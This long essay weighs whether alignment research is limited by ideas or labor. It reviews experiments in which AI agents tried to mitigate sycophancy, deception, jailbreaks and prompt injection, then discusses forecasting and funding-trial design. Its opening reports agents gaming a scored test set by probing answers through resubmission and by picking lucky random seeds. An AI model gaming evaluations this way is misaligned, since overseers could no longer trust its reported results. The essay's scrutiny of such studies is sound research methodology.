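The agents could submit as often as they liked and got a score every time, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. Some also cheated. One way was to change the answer to a single test question and resubmit to see whether the score rose, which reveals the correct answer. Another was to train with many random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that fix the chance elements of training), keep the model that happened to score best, and use it to train the next one. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified hacks of this sort, but even a method developed without cheating will look somewhat better than it is if it wins after hundreds of hours of scoring.

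New data test a method more fairly than the data it was developed on, so the researchers took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and applied them to judging math answers and computer code. They could adjust settings but not the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code than for math.

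The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's marks is to be right, trains the student on those estimates, and then uses the student to improve them. It improved the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. In the technical account by Wen and colleagues, this method had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, well below the best method's 0.97, so the trial doesn't show how the best method would do in production. Anthropic nevertheless describes the method it tried as the agents' most effective, and Clark and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeat the description.

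Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's preferences properly because they asked it only for a one-word choice between A and B. This explanation may be right, but they offered it after seeing the result. If they had recorded beforehand how much improvement they expected from the method, and what they would conclude if there was none, the trial would be better evidence of whether the agents had found a general idea or a trick that suited two small models.

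### August: thirty human ideas against the agents' own

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known kinds of misbehavior. These include sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, and jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get the model to comply. For each kind, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train it out of a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

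Each team tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark is how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. This check was fairly loose. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score on all ten failures, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points, but the samples were too small for drops of that size to count as clear damage.

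According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap on each failure. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and knew which benchmarks would count, but they couldn't see a score and try again. Chen and colleagues ran each idea with three random seeds. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. But on three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so there was little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

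Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because one side could iterate and the other couldn't. They also warn that the agents' figure is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, luck alone would make the top one look about 8 points better than it was. The best of four human ideas, roughly the number per failure, would gain only about 3 points. A bias of that size could matter where the margin was small, but it can't account for the result on deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs and the six human proposals averaged 20 percent.

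A separate audit suggests that much of the improvement at the top of the rankings had little value. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behavior and a judge grades the response from 1 (safe) to 10. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method halfway up the rankings scored 2.5, and the winner scored 2.1. On deception, the winner did no better than the mid-ranked method. They audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, the benchmark score overstates the value of extra agent-hours.

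They then used the human ideas as starting points. In 30 new runs, every agent in the team received a full write-up of the same idea and instructions to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own direction. Both sets of runs did about equally well.

### Why directions helped once and not again

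In April, each agent got a different, vague direction. These nine directions mainly gave the agents places to look, and the differences between them kept the agents apart. In the August runs, all five agents on a team got the same full method to build, which did nothing to spread them out. August's guidance was more like the pool of ready-made ideas that had done badly in April's development runs, although people wrote the guidance and Claude wrote the pool.

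Chen and colleagues tested part of this explanation. On jailbreaks, they compared teams with no human idea, teams sharing one idea, and teams whose five agents each got a different idea, with seven runs of each kind. The different ideas didn't help either, and the unguided teams finished highest, though not by a clear margin. Teams with five ideas began with a diversity of 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, on a scale where 0 means that all methods belong to one family and 3 means that eight families are equally common. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits.

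Low diversity did much less harm in August than in April. Across the ten failures, agents kept improving their scores while the variety of their methods stayed flat or fell slightly. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a published paper. Crowding into one approach is a problem if the approach is poor, but not if it is good and needs refining. The August failures had large literatures in which agents could find a good approach, whereas the four published methods that the researchers tuned for weak-to-strong supervision had reached only 0.23.

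The August agents also received those literatures before they started. Four other agents searched for earlier work and wrote a shared survey that gave each method's main idea and a recipe for reproducing it. Teams with and without a human idea both had such a survey. Comparing them therefore tests whether agents who have already read a survey full of human ideas benefit from one more. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't test whether human ideas help.

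On deception, the agents would often have found the experimenters' extra idea anyway. The best human proposal and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it. Both cited earlier papers on this kind of training, so the idea was already available to the agents.

The survey may have mattered more than the human ideas. A team working on sycophancy with no internet access closed 29.4 percent of the gap with a survey and 20.7 percent without one. But each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these 8.7 points.

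The August agents also used a newer model, and the two experiments used different problems and scores. Any of these differences could have contributed, as could chance in April's comparison of two teams. The missing experiment would use one problem and separately vary whether agents get a literature survey and whether they get no direction, different vague directions or different full methods. If vague directions helped only the agents without a survey, the two results would be consistent. If they helped neither group, April's result was probably luck or specific to its problem.

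### What each hypothesis would have predicted

The predictions in the table are reconstructions, since nobody registered any. They treat agents as added labor and apply each hypothesis to the problem in the experiment, not to alignment research as a whole.

| Comparison | Steady work | Idea lottery | Scarce ideas | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 agent-hours after the human baseline (Wen and colleagues) | Large gain | Large gain, probably in jumps | Little gain | PGR rose from 0.23 to 0.97 |
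| Different vague directions against none (Wen and colleagues) | Gain only if agents would otherwise repeat each other's work | Gain, because agents search in different places | Little difference, both teams low | Directed team faster and higher; undirected team still well above the baseline |
| Agents' search against human ideas without iteration (Chen and colleagues) | Agents win by doing more work | Agents win by trying more ideas | People win if they have the missing idea | Agents ahead on all seven failures |
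| One human idea against none (Chen and colleagues) | No difference | Head start if the idea was missing | Large gain if the idea was missing | No difference |
| Five human ideas against one or none (Chen and colleagues) | No difference | Gain if one of the five was missing | Large gain if one of the five was missing | No gain |

The hypothesis that ideas are scarce fits these results worst. If these problems had required an insight that more searching couldn't supply, 800 hours of agent work should not have closed most of the gap in April, and agents should not have outperformed every human idea within hours in August. The hypothesis could survive only if the agents were better than people at coming up with the missing ideas, in which case they were more than added labor.

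It is harder to tell whether the research is steady work or a lottery. The April comparison looks like a lottery in which undirected agents all try the same idea. But assigning directions also divides up the work, which would help even nine people doing a routine job if they otherwise all did the same part of it. The August comparisons look like steady work, but they would look the same if the agents already had every idea that the people offered.

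Another August experiment comes closer to separating ideas from labor, because it limited the techniques some teams could use to reduce sycophancy. One team could use only plain fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, though it could create any examples it liked from the model's own output. It closed 4.5 percent of the gap. A second team could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and closed 18.7 percent. A team with no such restrictions closed 26.4 percent. Of these teams, the most restricted proposed the most methods and still came last, so extra labor did not make up for lacking the right technique. Each result comes from one run on one failure, and the technique was already in the literature, so the experiment doesn't show that alignment research lacks ideas. It does illustrate how a project short of ideas might look,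 with a busy team running many experiments but barely improving its score.

Two week-long runs also reached a plateau. In one, twelve agents tried to correct ten kinds of failure at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. Their best valid score rose from 4.18 after two hours to 20.19 after a day and 38.66 by the third day. Another 112 submissions over 80 hours did not improve on it. Every submission that scored higher had failed a check because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Perhaps no method can do much better without more refusals, or perhaps one can and nobody has thought of it. Chen and colleagues think such a method may well exist. A funder deciding whether to pay for a second week could register a forecast at this point, since the two possibilities imply different gains from adding agents and from suggesting a new idea.

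None of this shows that people who think alignment is limited by ideas were wrong. Someone who agrees with Soares could say that Soares never expected ideas to be scarce for problems that already have a published literature and a numerical score, and that the missing ideas concern something else. That may be a fair description of Soares's view, but his supporters could have said it whatever the agents had done. To learn from such experiments, the two sides need to say before the agents start which problems they expect the agents to solve.

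### Expectations that nobody wrote down

Wen and colleagues write that their agents succeeded in many directions where the researchers had expected them to fail. This comes closer to a test of forecasts than anything else in either study. But they don't say which directions these were, how confident anyone was, or when anyone formed the expectation, and they mention no written record of it. They also report, again apparently from memory, that none of them predicted the ways the agents cheated.

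The researchers may well remember their expectations accurately. Hindsight bias tends to make people think they expected what happened, and they remember expecting the opposite. But a surprising success makes a better story than an expected one. And without a list of forecasts, readers can't tell how many of the failed directions the researchers had expected to work. For example, approaches using reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models, and nobody has said whether that was a surprise.

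Recording forecasts before launch would have taken perhaps an hour. Each researcher could have written down, for each of the nine directions, the probability that its agent would reach a PGR of 0.5 within 100 hours. Suppose one researcher had given 20 percent for each of five directions, and four of the five had then succeeded. That forecast implies a chance of less than 1 in 100 of at least four successes. If a colleague had said 70 percent for each, the implied chance would be slightly better than even. These figures treat the agents as independent, but the agents shared findings on a forum, and a real analysis would have to allow for that. Readers would know from such a record how surprising the result was and whose expectations it supported.

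Even that would not reveal why the researchers had expected failure. They might have thought that a direction contained no good idea, or that it contained one that would take too much work to develop. Success would be evidence about judging ideas in the first case and about the value of labor in the second. A second probability for each direction, for reaching the same score in 10 hours instead of 100, would have helped to distinguish the two. A researcher who thought a direction was hopeless would have given low probabilities for both, while one who thought it was merely laborious would have given a much higher probability for 100 hours than for 10.

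The August experiment was even closer to having such a record. Before each method ran, an agent had to write a description of it that nobody could change after seeing the result. The description gave reasons for expecting the method to work but no expected score. Adding one line with that score would have produced a dated forecast for each of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed.

### Problems without a benchmark

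Both experiments used problems that could be scored, and the researchers chose them for that reason. Anthropic calls weak-to-strong supervision unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten failures with finding out what a model knows but doesn't report, which has no comparable benchmark. They write that the agents have nothing to work toward if a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a test for it.

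People had therefore finished a large part of the research before the agents began. They had decided what should count as deception or sycophancy, built benchmarks for each, and checked by hand about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark. Africa calls this work formalization. Neither experiment measured how long it took or whether more people or agents would have sped it up, so the agents' speed at improving scores is not evidence about whether formalization is limited by ideas or by labor.

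Having a benchmark isn't always enough either. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap. On two other benchmarks that the agents hadn't been working on, it closed 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent, meaning the model got worse on the second. Someone who saw only the first result would conclude that labor had solved the problem. The researchers could tell it hadn't because there were other benchmarks for the same failure, and a less familiar problem might have none.

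In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the August paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. In the later version they dropped "objective", changed "reliably mitigate" in the title to "mitigate", and added that the failures were "well-characterized". The narrower title fits the evidence better because people chose the benchmarks and a language model graded the answers on some of them.

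*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to study agents on less tidy research. Experimenters would take the notes, drafts and code from a finished project, cut the record off partway through, and compare how well agents and people continue from there. They could also give agents and non-experts a problem that other researchers solved after the model's training data ended, and check whether they reach the known result. In both cases the finished work provides an answer to compare with, even if the original researchers had no benchmark. Forecasters could predict how far each team would get with more labor or with a hint from the real solution. But these tests can use only solved problems, so if alignment does depend on missing ideas, they would leave out the problems that matter most.

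## Choosing a result that can be judged

A registered forecast needs a result that somebody can check on the due date, but the easiest results to check are often not the ones alignment researchers care about most. A funder could pick a benchmark score, a panel's opinion of a new concept, or something in between. The choice can also bias the comparison, because some results favor the labor-limited claim more than others.

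### Five kinds of result

The option that takes the least effort is a score on a fixed benchmark, which a computer can often calculate in minutes. It is also the easiest to game, because the team can see the questions, practice on them, and tune its method to their quirks. In the August experiment by Chen and colleagues, one team of agents did well on the benchmark it was working on but barely improved on another benchmark for the same failure.

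A hidden test uses questions the team has never seen, so it better shows whether the method works on the problem itself. Somebody outside the team has to write those questions, keep them secret and replace them after use. The team should get a single score, after the deadline, because some of Anthropic's April agents worked out hidden answers by changing one submitted answer at a time and watching their score.

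Testing a method on a larger model shows whether it depends on the small model the team developed it on. This takes a lot of compute and usually a laboratory's cooperation. Testers can also choose which method to transfer, adjust its settings until the score rises, or explain away a disappointing score. Forecasters therefore need to know beforehand which method the testers will transfer, how many settings they may change, and how large an improvement would have to be to distinguish it from noise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, whose behavior they can still judge, so even a clear success may not carry over to stronger models.

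A proof is easy to check once somebody has written down exactly what it should prove, and software can verify every step of a fully formal proof. The hard part is stating the theorem, which is the formalization work that Africa considers the bottleneck. A team can game this kind of result by proving a weaker statement or by adding an assumption that no real AI system satisfies, so the registration should contain the exact statement to be proved. It should also specify how a counterexample will be scored. Showing that a hoped-for guarantee is impossible may be the most useful thing a project does, but it would count as a failure if the forecast was only about finding a proof.

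Some work has neither a score nor a theorem, such as a new definition of deception or an argument that a popular research direction can't succeed. An expert panel can judge it, but the verdict measures the experts' opinion of the work, not whether it is right. Careful reading takes days of the experts' time, which is scarce. A team can also influence the verdict with polished writing or by helping choose the panel. Panels are inconsistent, too. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

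More judges help if their mistakes are independent. If each is wrong a quarter of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 16 percent of the time and a majority of five about 10 percent. But people trained in the same field often make the same mistakes, and then a bigger panel makes an error look more convincing without making it less likely.

### Wording the question

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, shows how hard it is to write questions about alignment that a judge can answer. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned it to get a more accurate picture of future AI progress. One question is whether anybody will manage to predict, using only interpretability methods, that a large AI will misbehave. Its authors define "large" as costing more than $10 million to train, but leave "interpretability method" under-defined. Another question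 concerns models that "behave worse" when they think nobody is observing them, a phrase the authors admit is ambiguous. A third is whether an AI will have invented "at least one promising alignment idea" by 2030, with no definition of "promising" and no limit on how much help the AI may have had.

For such cases the authors propose a "resolution council" that would make a subjective judgment. This is better than having no judge, but forecasters then have to predict the council's standards as well as the research results. Two people who agree about what a project will produce could give very different probabilities because they disagree about how strict the council will be.

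Secrecy can also distort a result. The list contains two versions of a question about how many AI companies will have let an outside group examine a model before release. One version covers all such companies, and the other covers only those publicly known to have done so. The authors think only the public version suits a forecasting tournament. But a company can change the answer to that version by publishing or withholding a report, without changing its testing. In a registry, a laboratory could likewise hide an unwelcome result by withholding its report, so a missing report should count as a failure.

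The questions closest to the dispute over ideas and labor are about how much each $10 million of research would raise the chance of some success. Someone who thinks interpretability is short of ideas should answer close to zero. Nobody can check the answer, because the money is either spent or not, and we can observe only one of the two outcomes. The paper makes a similar comment about a question that compares two possible policies, which it describes as better suited to estimation than to forecasting. To test such an estimate, a funder needs to fund only some of several comparable projects.

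Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether quadrupling a team would help it reduce sycophancy. A bad question would be "Will the larger team make major progress on sycophancy by next summer?" Nobody could say what counts as major, on which model, or who decides. A better one would be "Will the team submit a method by June 30, 2027 that brings the named model's sycophancy rate down to 20 percent or less?", with these rules attached (the figures are invented):

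| Part of the question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model gives in to at most 20 percent of users who are wrong, down from 60 percent before training. It must also still agree with at least 95 percent of users who are right. |
| Date | The team's last submission before 23:59 UTC on June 30, 2027 counts. If there is none, the answer is no. |
| Test set | An outside group writes 1,000 conversations in which the user is wrong and 500 in which the user is right. The team never sees them, and the group runs the test once. |
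| Judge | A specified version of a language model marks every reply. Two people who don't know which team had extra staff re-mark 200 of them. If they overturn more than 10, people mark all 1,500. |
| Ambiguous cases | A reply that takes no position counts as a failure. If the conversations leak, the group uses a reserve set. Three named outsiders settle anything else by majority vote within two weeks and publish their reasons. |

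Forecasters would answer this question twice, once for the team with its present staff and once for the larger team.

The rule about users who are right excludes a model that avoids flattery by contradicting everybody. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), working with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), looked for such loopholes systematically. For each draft question, they imagined cases where the answer would be yes even though what they cared about hadn't happened, and cases where it would be no even though it had. Here, the answer would be no if a team found an excellent method on July 2, after the deadline, but this does little harm because the forecasters know about the deadline.

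McCaslin and colleagues also moved thresholds when the answer would otherwise have been nearly certain. It helps to ask forecasters for the expected percentage as well as a yes or no. With 1,000 conversations, a result near 20 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a team that reaches 19.8 percent differs little from one that reaches 20.4.

### The bias toward measurable problems

People could write the sycophancy question because they already know what sycophancy is, how to test for it and roughly what sort of training might reduce it. This is a serious problem for forecast registration, because people who can specify a result in advance often know a good deal about how to get it, and extra labor is then useful. If a problem still needs a new idea, there may be nobody who can describe what success would look like. A registry will therefore tend to fill up with problems on which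 labor helps, and its overall tally will favor the claim that research is limited by labor, even if every test in it is fair.

The effect could be large. Suppose 40 of 100 alignment projects are labor-limited and 60 are idea-limited. If people can write a usable question for 80 percent of the labor-limited projects but only 20 percent of the others, the registry will contain 32 labor-limited projects and 12 idea-limited ones. Someone who read only the registry would conclude that 73 percent of alignment projects are limited by labor, when the true figure is 40 percent.

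*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reasons to expect this problem to be worse in alignment than elsewhere. In it, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can usually measure what they want directly. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do harm once in use, and they can't safely find out by letting it try. So they measure substitutes, such as honesty tests or the behavior of weaker models, and someone has to judge how much those substitutes show. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgment is systematically flawed on many fuzzy tasks, so asking people for a verdict doesn't make up for the lack of a direct measurement.

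They also worry about how researchers combine evidence. Ten papers might each suggest that a model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). But if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models work, together they may provide little more evidence than one. Ten successes in a registry could have the same weakness if all ten benchmarks came from one way of thinking about the problem.

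Adding AI agents makes the judging even harder. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that people miss. A laboratory that quadruples its agents might get four times as much persuasive but mistaken work, and a panel might record a gain that doesn't exist. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better-trained judges or structured expert discussion would be enough to prevent this.

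The objection is right about the direction of the bias, but people can specify a result without knowing how to reach it. Mathematicians can state a conjecture exactly and then wait a century for the idea that proves it. A registry can therefore include some idea-limited problems without relying on anyone's opinion, as long as somebody has formalized them. Otherwise, it needs some form of human judgment.

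### Judging open-ended research

A registry could adapt a method that Kirgis and colleagues tried for getting such verdicts. In what they call a *shadow evaluation*, they gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had the paper's authors grade the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

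The research questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit to run itself, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. It reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem without help. But the graders rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The second paper's grader objected that Claude had concluded that no signal of the kind it tested could work because the few it tried had failed.

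Twelve coauthors of the study made forecasts before seeing any results. Their median probability that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30 percent. They gave 60 percent to the more modest result that the agents would find something of interest to the original authors, and the agents did. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical trouble expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. These forecasts are close to what a registry would contain, except that the forecasters hadn't seen the two research questions and no one asked them what a bigger budget would achieve.

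Kirgis and colleagues believe more time would have produced a longer paper with the same central faults, which is what someone who thinks the agents lacked ideas would predict. Running the same agents with twice the budget would test this, but the result could be hard to interpret because both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent and might not have used any more. A bigger budget might well have helped when the researchers repeated the tabular project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and began scaling up a candidate only after most of the money was gone.

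The design needs some changes before a registry could use it. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. It would be fairer to send other specialists unlabeled papers, including the original human paper and papers by teams that had extra labor or a hint. An editor would have to make the papers similar in style, because the agents' dense and heavily hedged writing would reveal which ones they wrote.

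Including a good paper would also test the judges. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, although one outside AI reviewing tool they consulted did for early drafts. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviews that rejected them recognized poor work or would have rejected anything. A panel that rejects nearly everything would bias the registry toward the claim that research is limited by ideas, because quadrupling the labor would appear to change nothing even if the work improved from terrible to mediocre. Scoring papers on a scale, rather than only accepting or rejecting them, reduces this problem.

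It is also better to ask for separate scores for the idea and the execution. The persona paper got 3 out of 4 for originality but only 2 out of 6 overall. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or got locked into an early conclusion, and a single "reject" can't settle that.

Blinding prevents favoritism but not mistakes that all the judges share. One partial check is to give a panel problems that are hard for its members but easy for specialists in another field, and see how often it gets them wrong. Bowkis and colleagues propose using such problems to test other methods of supervision. A panel that did badly would deserve little trust on harder questions, but one that did well could still be wrong on questions that specialists also get wrong.

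Another option is to judge the work by what other researchers later do with it. *AI safety forecasting questions* includes a template for asking whether some source will judge, in hindsight, that a research agenda was worth a $10 million investment. For a new concept, forecasters could predict how many outside groups will use it in an experiment within two years. This is easy to count, but researchers can adopt a friend's concept as a favor, and wide use doesn't prove that an idea is right. Most 19th-century physicists accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves that turned out not to exist.

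A stricter test is whether the concept helps people predict something. Experimenters could give a new definition of deception to half of a group of researchers, and check whether that half predicts the results of unpublished experiments better than the other half. This resembles a proposal by Bowkis and colleagues to condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and score them by how well a separate agent can predict the original conclusions from them. But predicting the results of honesty tests is only useful if the tests measure honesty, a limit that Bowkis and colleagues point out in a related case.

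None of these methods removes the bias entirely, so the registry should report results separately for benchmark problems, formal problems and conceptual ones. It should also publish a list of the projects for which nobody could write a usable question. In the invented example above, that list would contain 56 of the 100 projects, so readers could see that the tests had covered less than half the field.

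### Finding questions that divide the two sides

Each test takes months of work, so it makes sense to choose results on which the two sides' forecasts differ widely. While studying whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, McCaslin and colleagues developed a method that could help identify such results. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. Each person gave a probability of extinction and then named earlier events that would change it a lot, leaving out events with less than about a 10 percent chance of happening. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own probability of extinction.

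A question has a high *value of information* if the expected change of mind is large, so a question about an event that would change minds greatly but almost certainly won't happen scores low. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). But there were only eight raters, and they may have mispredicted how their own minds would change. Metaculus' public question series *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs the extinction question with each of four of the most informative events.

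Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an alignment project is limited by labor, and another thinks the chance is 80 percent. They agree that a team four times as large would have a 75 percent chance of reaching some threshold if the project is limited by labor, and a 25 percent chance if it isn't. If the larger team reaches the threshold, the first researcher should move to 43 percent and the second to 92 percent. If it fails, they should move to 8 and 57 percent. Either way, the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 49. If they had chosen a threshold with chances of 55 and 45 percent instead, the gap would hardly shrink.

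In real disputes, people also disagree about what a result would mean. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to get 11 people worried about AI risk and 11 skeptics to find questions that would bring their views closer together. After eight weeks, one of their best questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two groups also mostly cared about different questions. The worried group's best ones tended to concern alignment, while the skeptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

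People who disagree about whether ideas or labor limit alignment research may need different evidence to change their minds. A registry should therefore take questions from both sides and have each forecaster write down beforehand how much a success or a failure would change their view. If one side says that no result on a project would change its mind, that project is a poor test, however far apart the forecasts are. Projects chosen because people disagree about them also aren't a representative sample of alignment research, so even a clear pattern among them wouldn't show what share of the field is limited by labor.

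Finding good questions this way takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two per interview in future. AI systems may be able to do some of the drafting. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system of web-research agents that generated 1,499 forecasting questions about real-world events and determined the answers several months later. Judging whether a conceptual advance is real is harder than looking up an event, so a registry using such a system would still need people for its conceptual questions.

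## Adding compute or researchers so that the effect can be seen

Sensible funders normally give extra compute to projects that would have succeeded anyway, so "project X got more compute and succeeded" doesn't test a forecast about compute, however well the question is worded.

Suppose extra compute has no effect on whether a project succeeds. Of 100 projects, 50 are promising and have a 60 percent chance of success, while the other 50 have a 20 percent chance. A funder who is fairly good at spotting promising projects gives extra compute to 40 of them and to 10 of the others. On average, 26 of the 50 projects with extra compute succeed, compared with 14 of the 50 without it, so compute seems to nearly double the chance of success. If the funder had picked the 50 projects at random, about 40 percent of each group would have succeeded.

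The bias can also go the other way. If managers send extra people mainly to projects in trouble, extra people will look harmful.

Resources also attract more resources. Williams reports in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* that applicants who just missed the cutoff for an important grant won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who just cleared it, partly because they were less likely to apply for further grants. A project that starts a trial with four times the compute may therefore end it with eight times the compute and a bigger staff. The trial needs a monthly log of what each project actually used.

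### Who gets the addition

The strongest design is to choose at random which of several comparable projects get extra compute or researchers. The funder might sort 20 projects into pairs of similar ones and collect forecasts of how each project would do with and without the addition. After that, a coin toss decides which project in each pair gets the extra resources. Apart from the addition, the two groups then differ only by chance.

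*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) discusses how to run trials of the way funders award grants. It recommends defining beforehand which projects the trial covers, what it compares, the outcome, how to summarize the difference, and how to handle events such as a researcher getting money from another source. Such events could easily spoil a trial of compute. If half of the teams randomly denied compute find the same amount elsewhere, the trial will show only about half of its effect. The trial will also understate the effect if teams denied compute borrow results from teams that received it.

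A random draw shows the average effect on the projects in the draw, but not directly which of them were short of ideas. In the earlier 12-month example, a quadrupled team finishes in 3 months if the project is steady work and in 9.75 if ideas are scarce. An even mix of the two kinds of project would average about 6.4 months, but so would a set of projects that all had an effort elasticity (λ) of 0.46. The individual finishing times would help distinguish the two sets, because those in the mixed set should cluster around 3 and 9.75 months.

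Few funders would give out compute entirely by chance, but some already hold a lottery among applicants of similar quality. At the British Academy, fellows check whether applications for small research grants are good enough, and about 60 percent then go into a draw. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing something similar in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of the council's shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers (95 percent credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). HERC, an Oxford health economics center involved in the study, calls the result inconclusive but an important proof of concept.

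A lottery can show whether winning a grant helps, but estimating λ also requires knowing how much extra work the money bought. If winning doubled a researcher's effort, and publications are a fair measure of progress, the interval for publications implies a λ between −0.58 and 0.48. That would exclude the 0.8 that someone who thinks research is labor-limited might expect. But losers may have had other grants, so winning may have raised effort by less than that. If it raised total effort by only 10 percent, the upper limit for λ would be about 3.5, and the same data would not exclude any value that people believe.

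Applicants to a lottery propose different projects, so the funder needs an outcome that applies to all of them, and publications are a crude measure of progress on alignment. Lotteries can also take many years to produce results. Stafford and colleagues imagine a trial in which a large British health funder compares awards by lottery with awards by a panel. Allocating enough grants would take 7.3 years, and the final data on patients would arrive in about year 17. The results might not apply to other funders, and even one funder's applicant pool can change. The British Academy received about 600 applications before it introduced its draw and over 1,100 in the latest round.

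If a funder insists on ranking applicants, researchers can still compare those just above the cutoff with those just below it, as in the study Williams describes. This works only if many applicants are close to the cutoff, and it gives no information about the best projects, which are well above it.

Staggered start dates are easier for funders to accept because every project eventually gets the extra compute or researchers. With 12 projects, a funder could draw lots for which three get extra staff in January, which three in April, and so on. Each quarter, the funder can compare the projects that already have the extra staff with those still waiting. This can show whether extra staff help within a few months, but not over two years, because by October every project has them. Teams that know help is coming in July may also put off their hardest work until then, which would exaggerate the effect.

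With AI agents, unlike with people, an experimenter can copy a whole project, including its notes and code, and continue it from the same point with one, four, or sixteen agents. Repeating each version ten times would show how much of the difference between team sizes is due to luck, which a comparison of single teams, like Anthropic's in April, can't show. The comparison requires that the copies not share a forum or a scoring server that leaks results. Even a clean result would apply only to the problem, model, and agents tested, and wouldn't show what more people would achieve.

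How the agents work together also matters. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, had groups of four agents speed up small programs for graphics processors. The agents either worked independently, shared findings, or shared findings and had specialized roles. The last arrangement produced the fastest program in all seven comparisons where the agents got a working result. But with the weaker of two models, agents that shared findings without roles produced a version of one program that was 31 percent slower than the version from independent work. A forecast about agents should therefore also specify how they share findings and divide the work. Zhou and colleagues report no uncertainty from repeated runs and no scaling curve, so their results can't be used to estimate λ.

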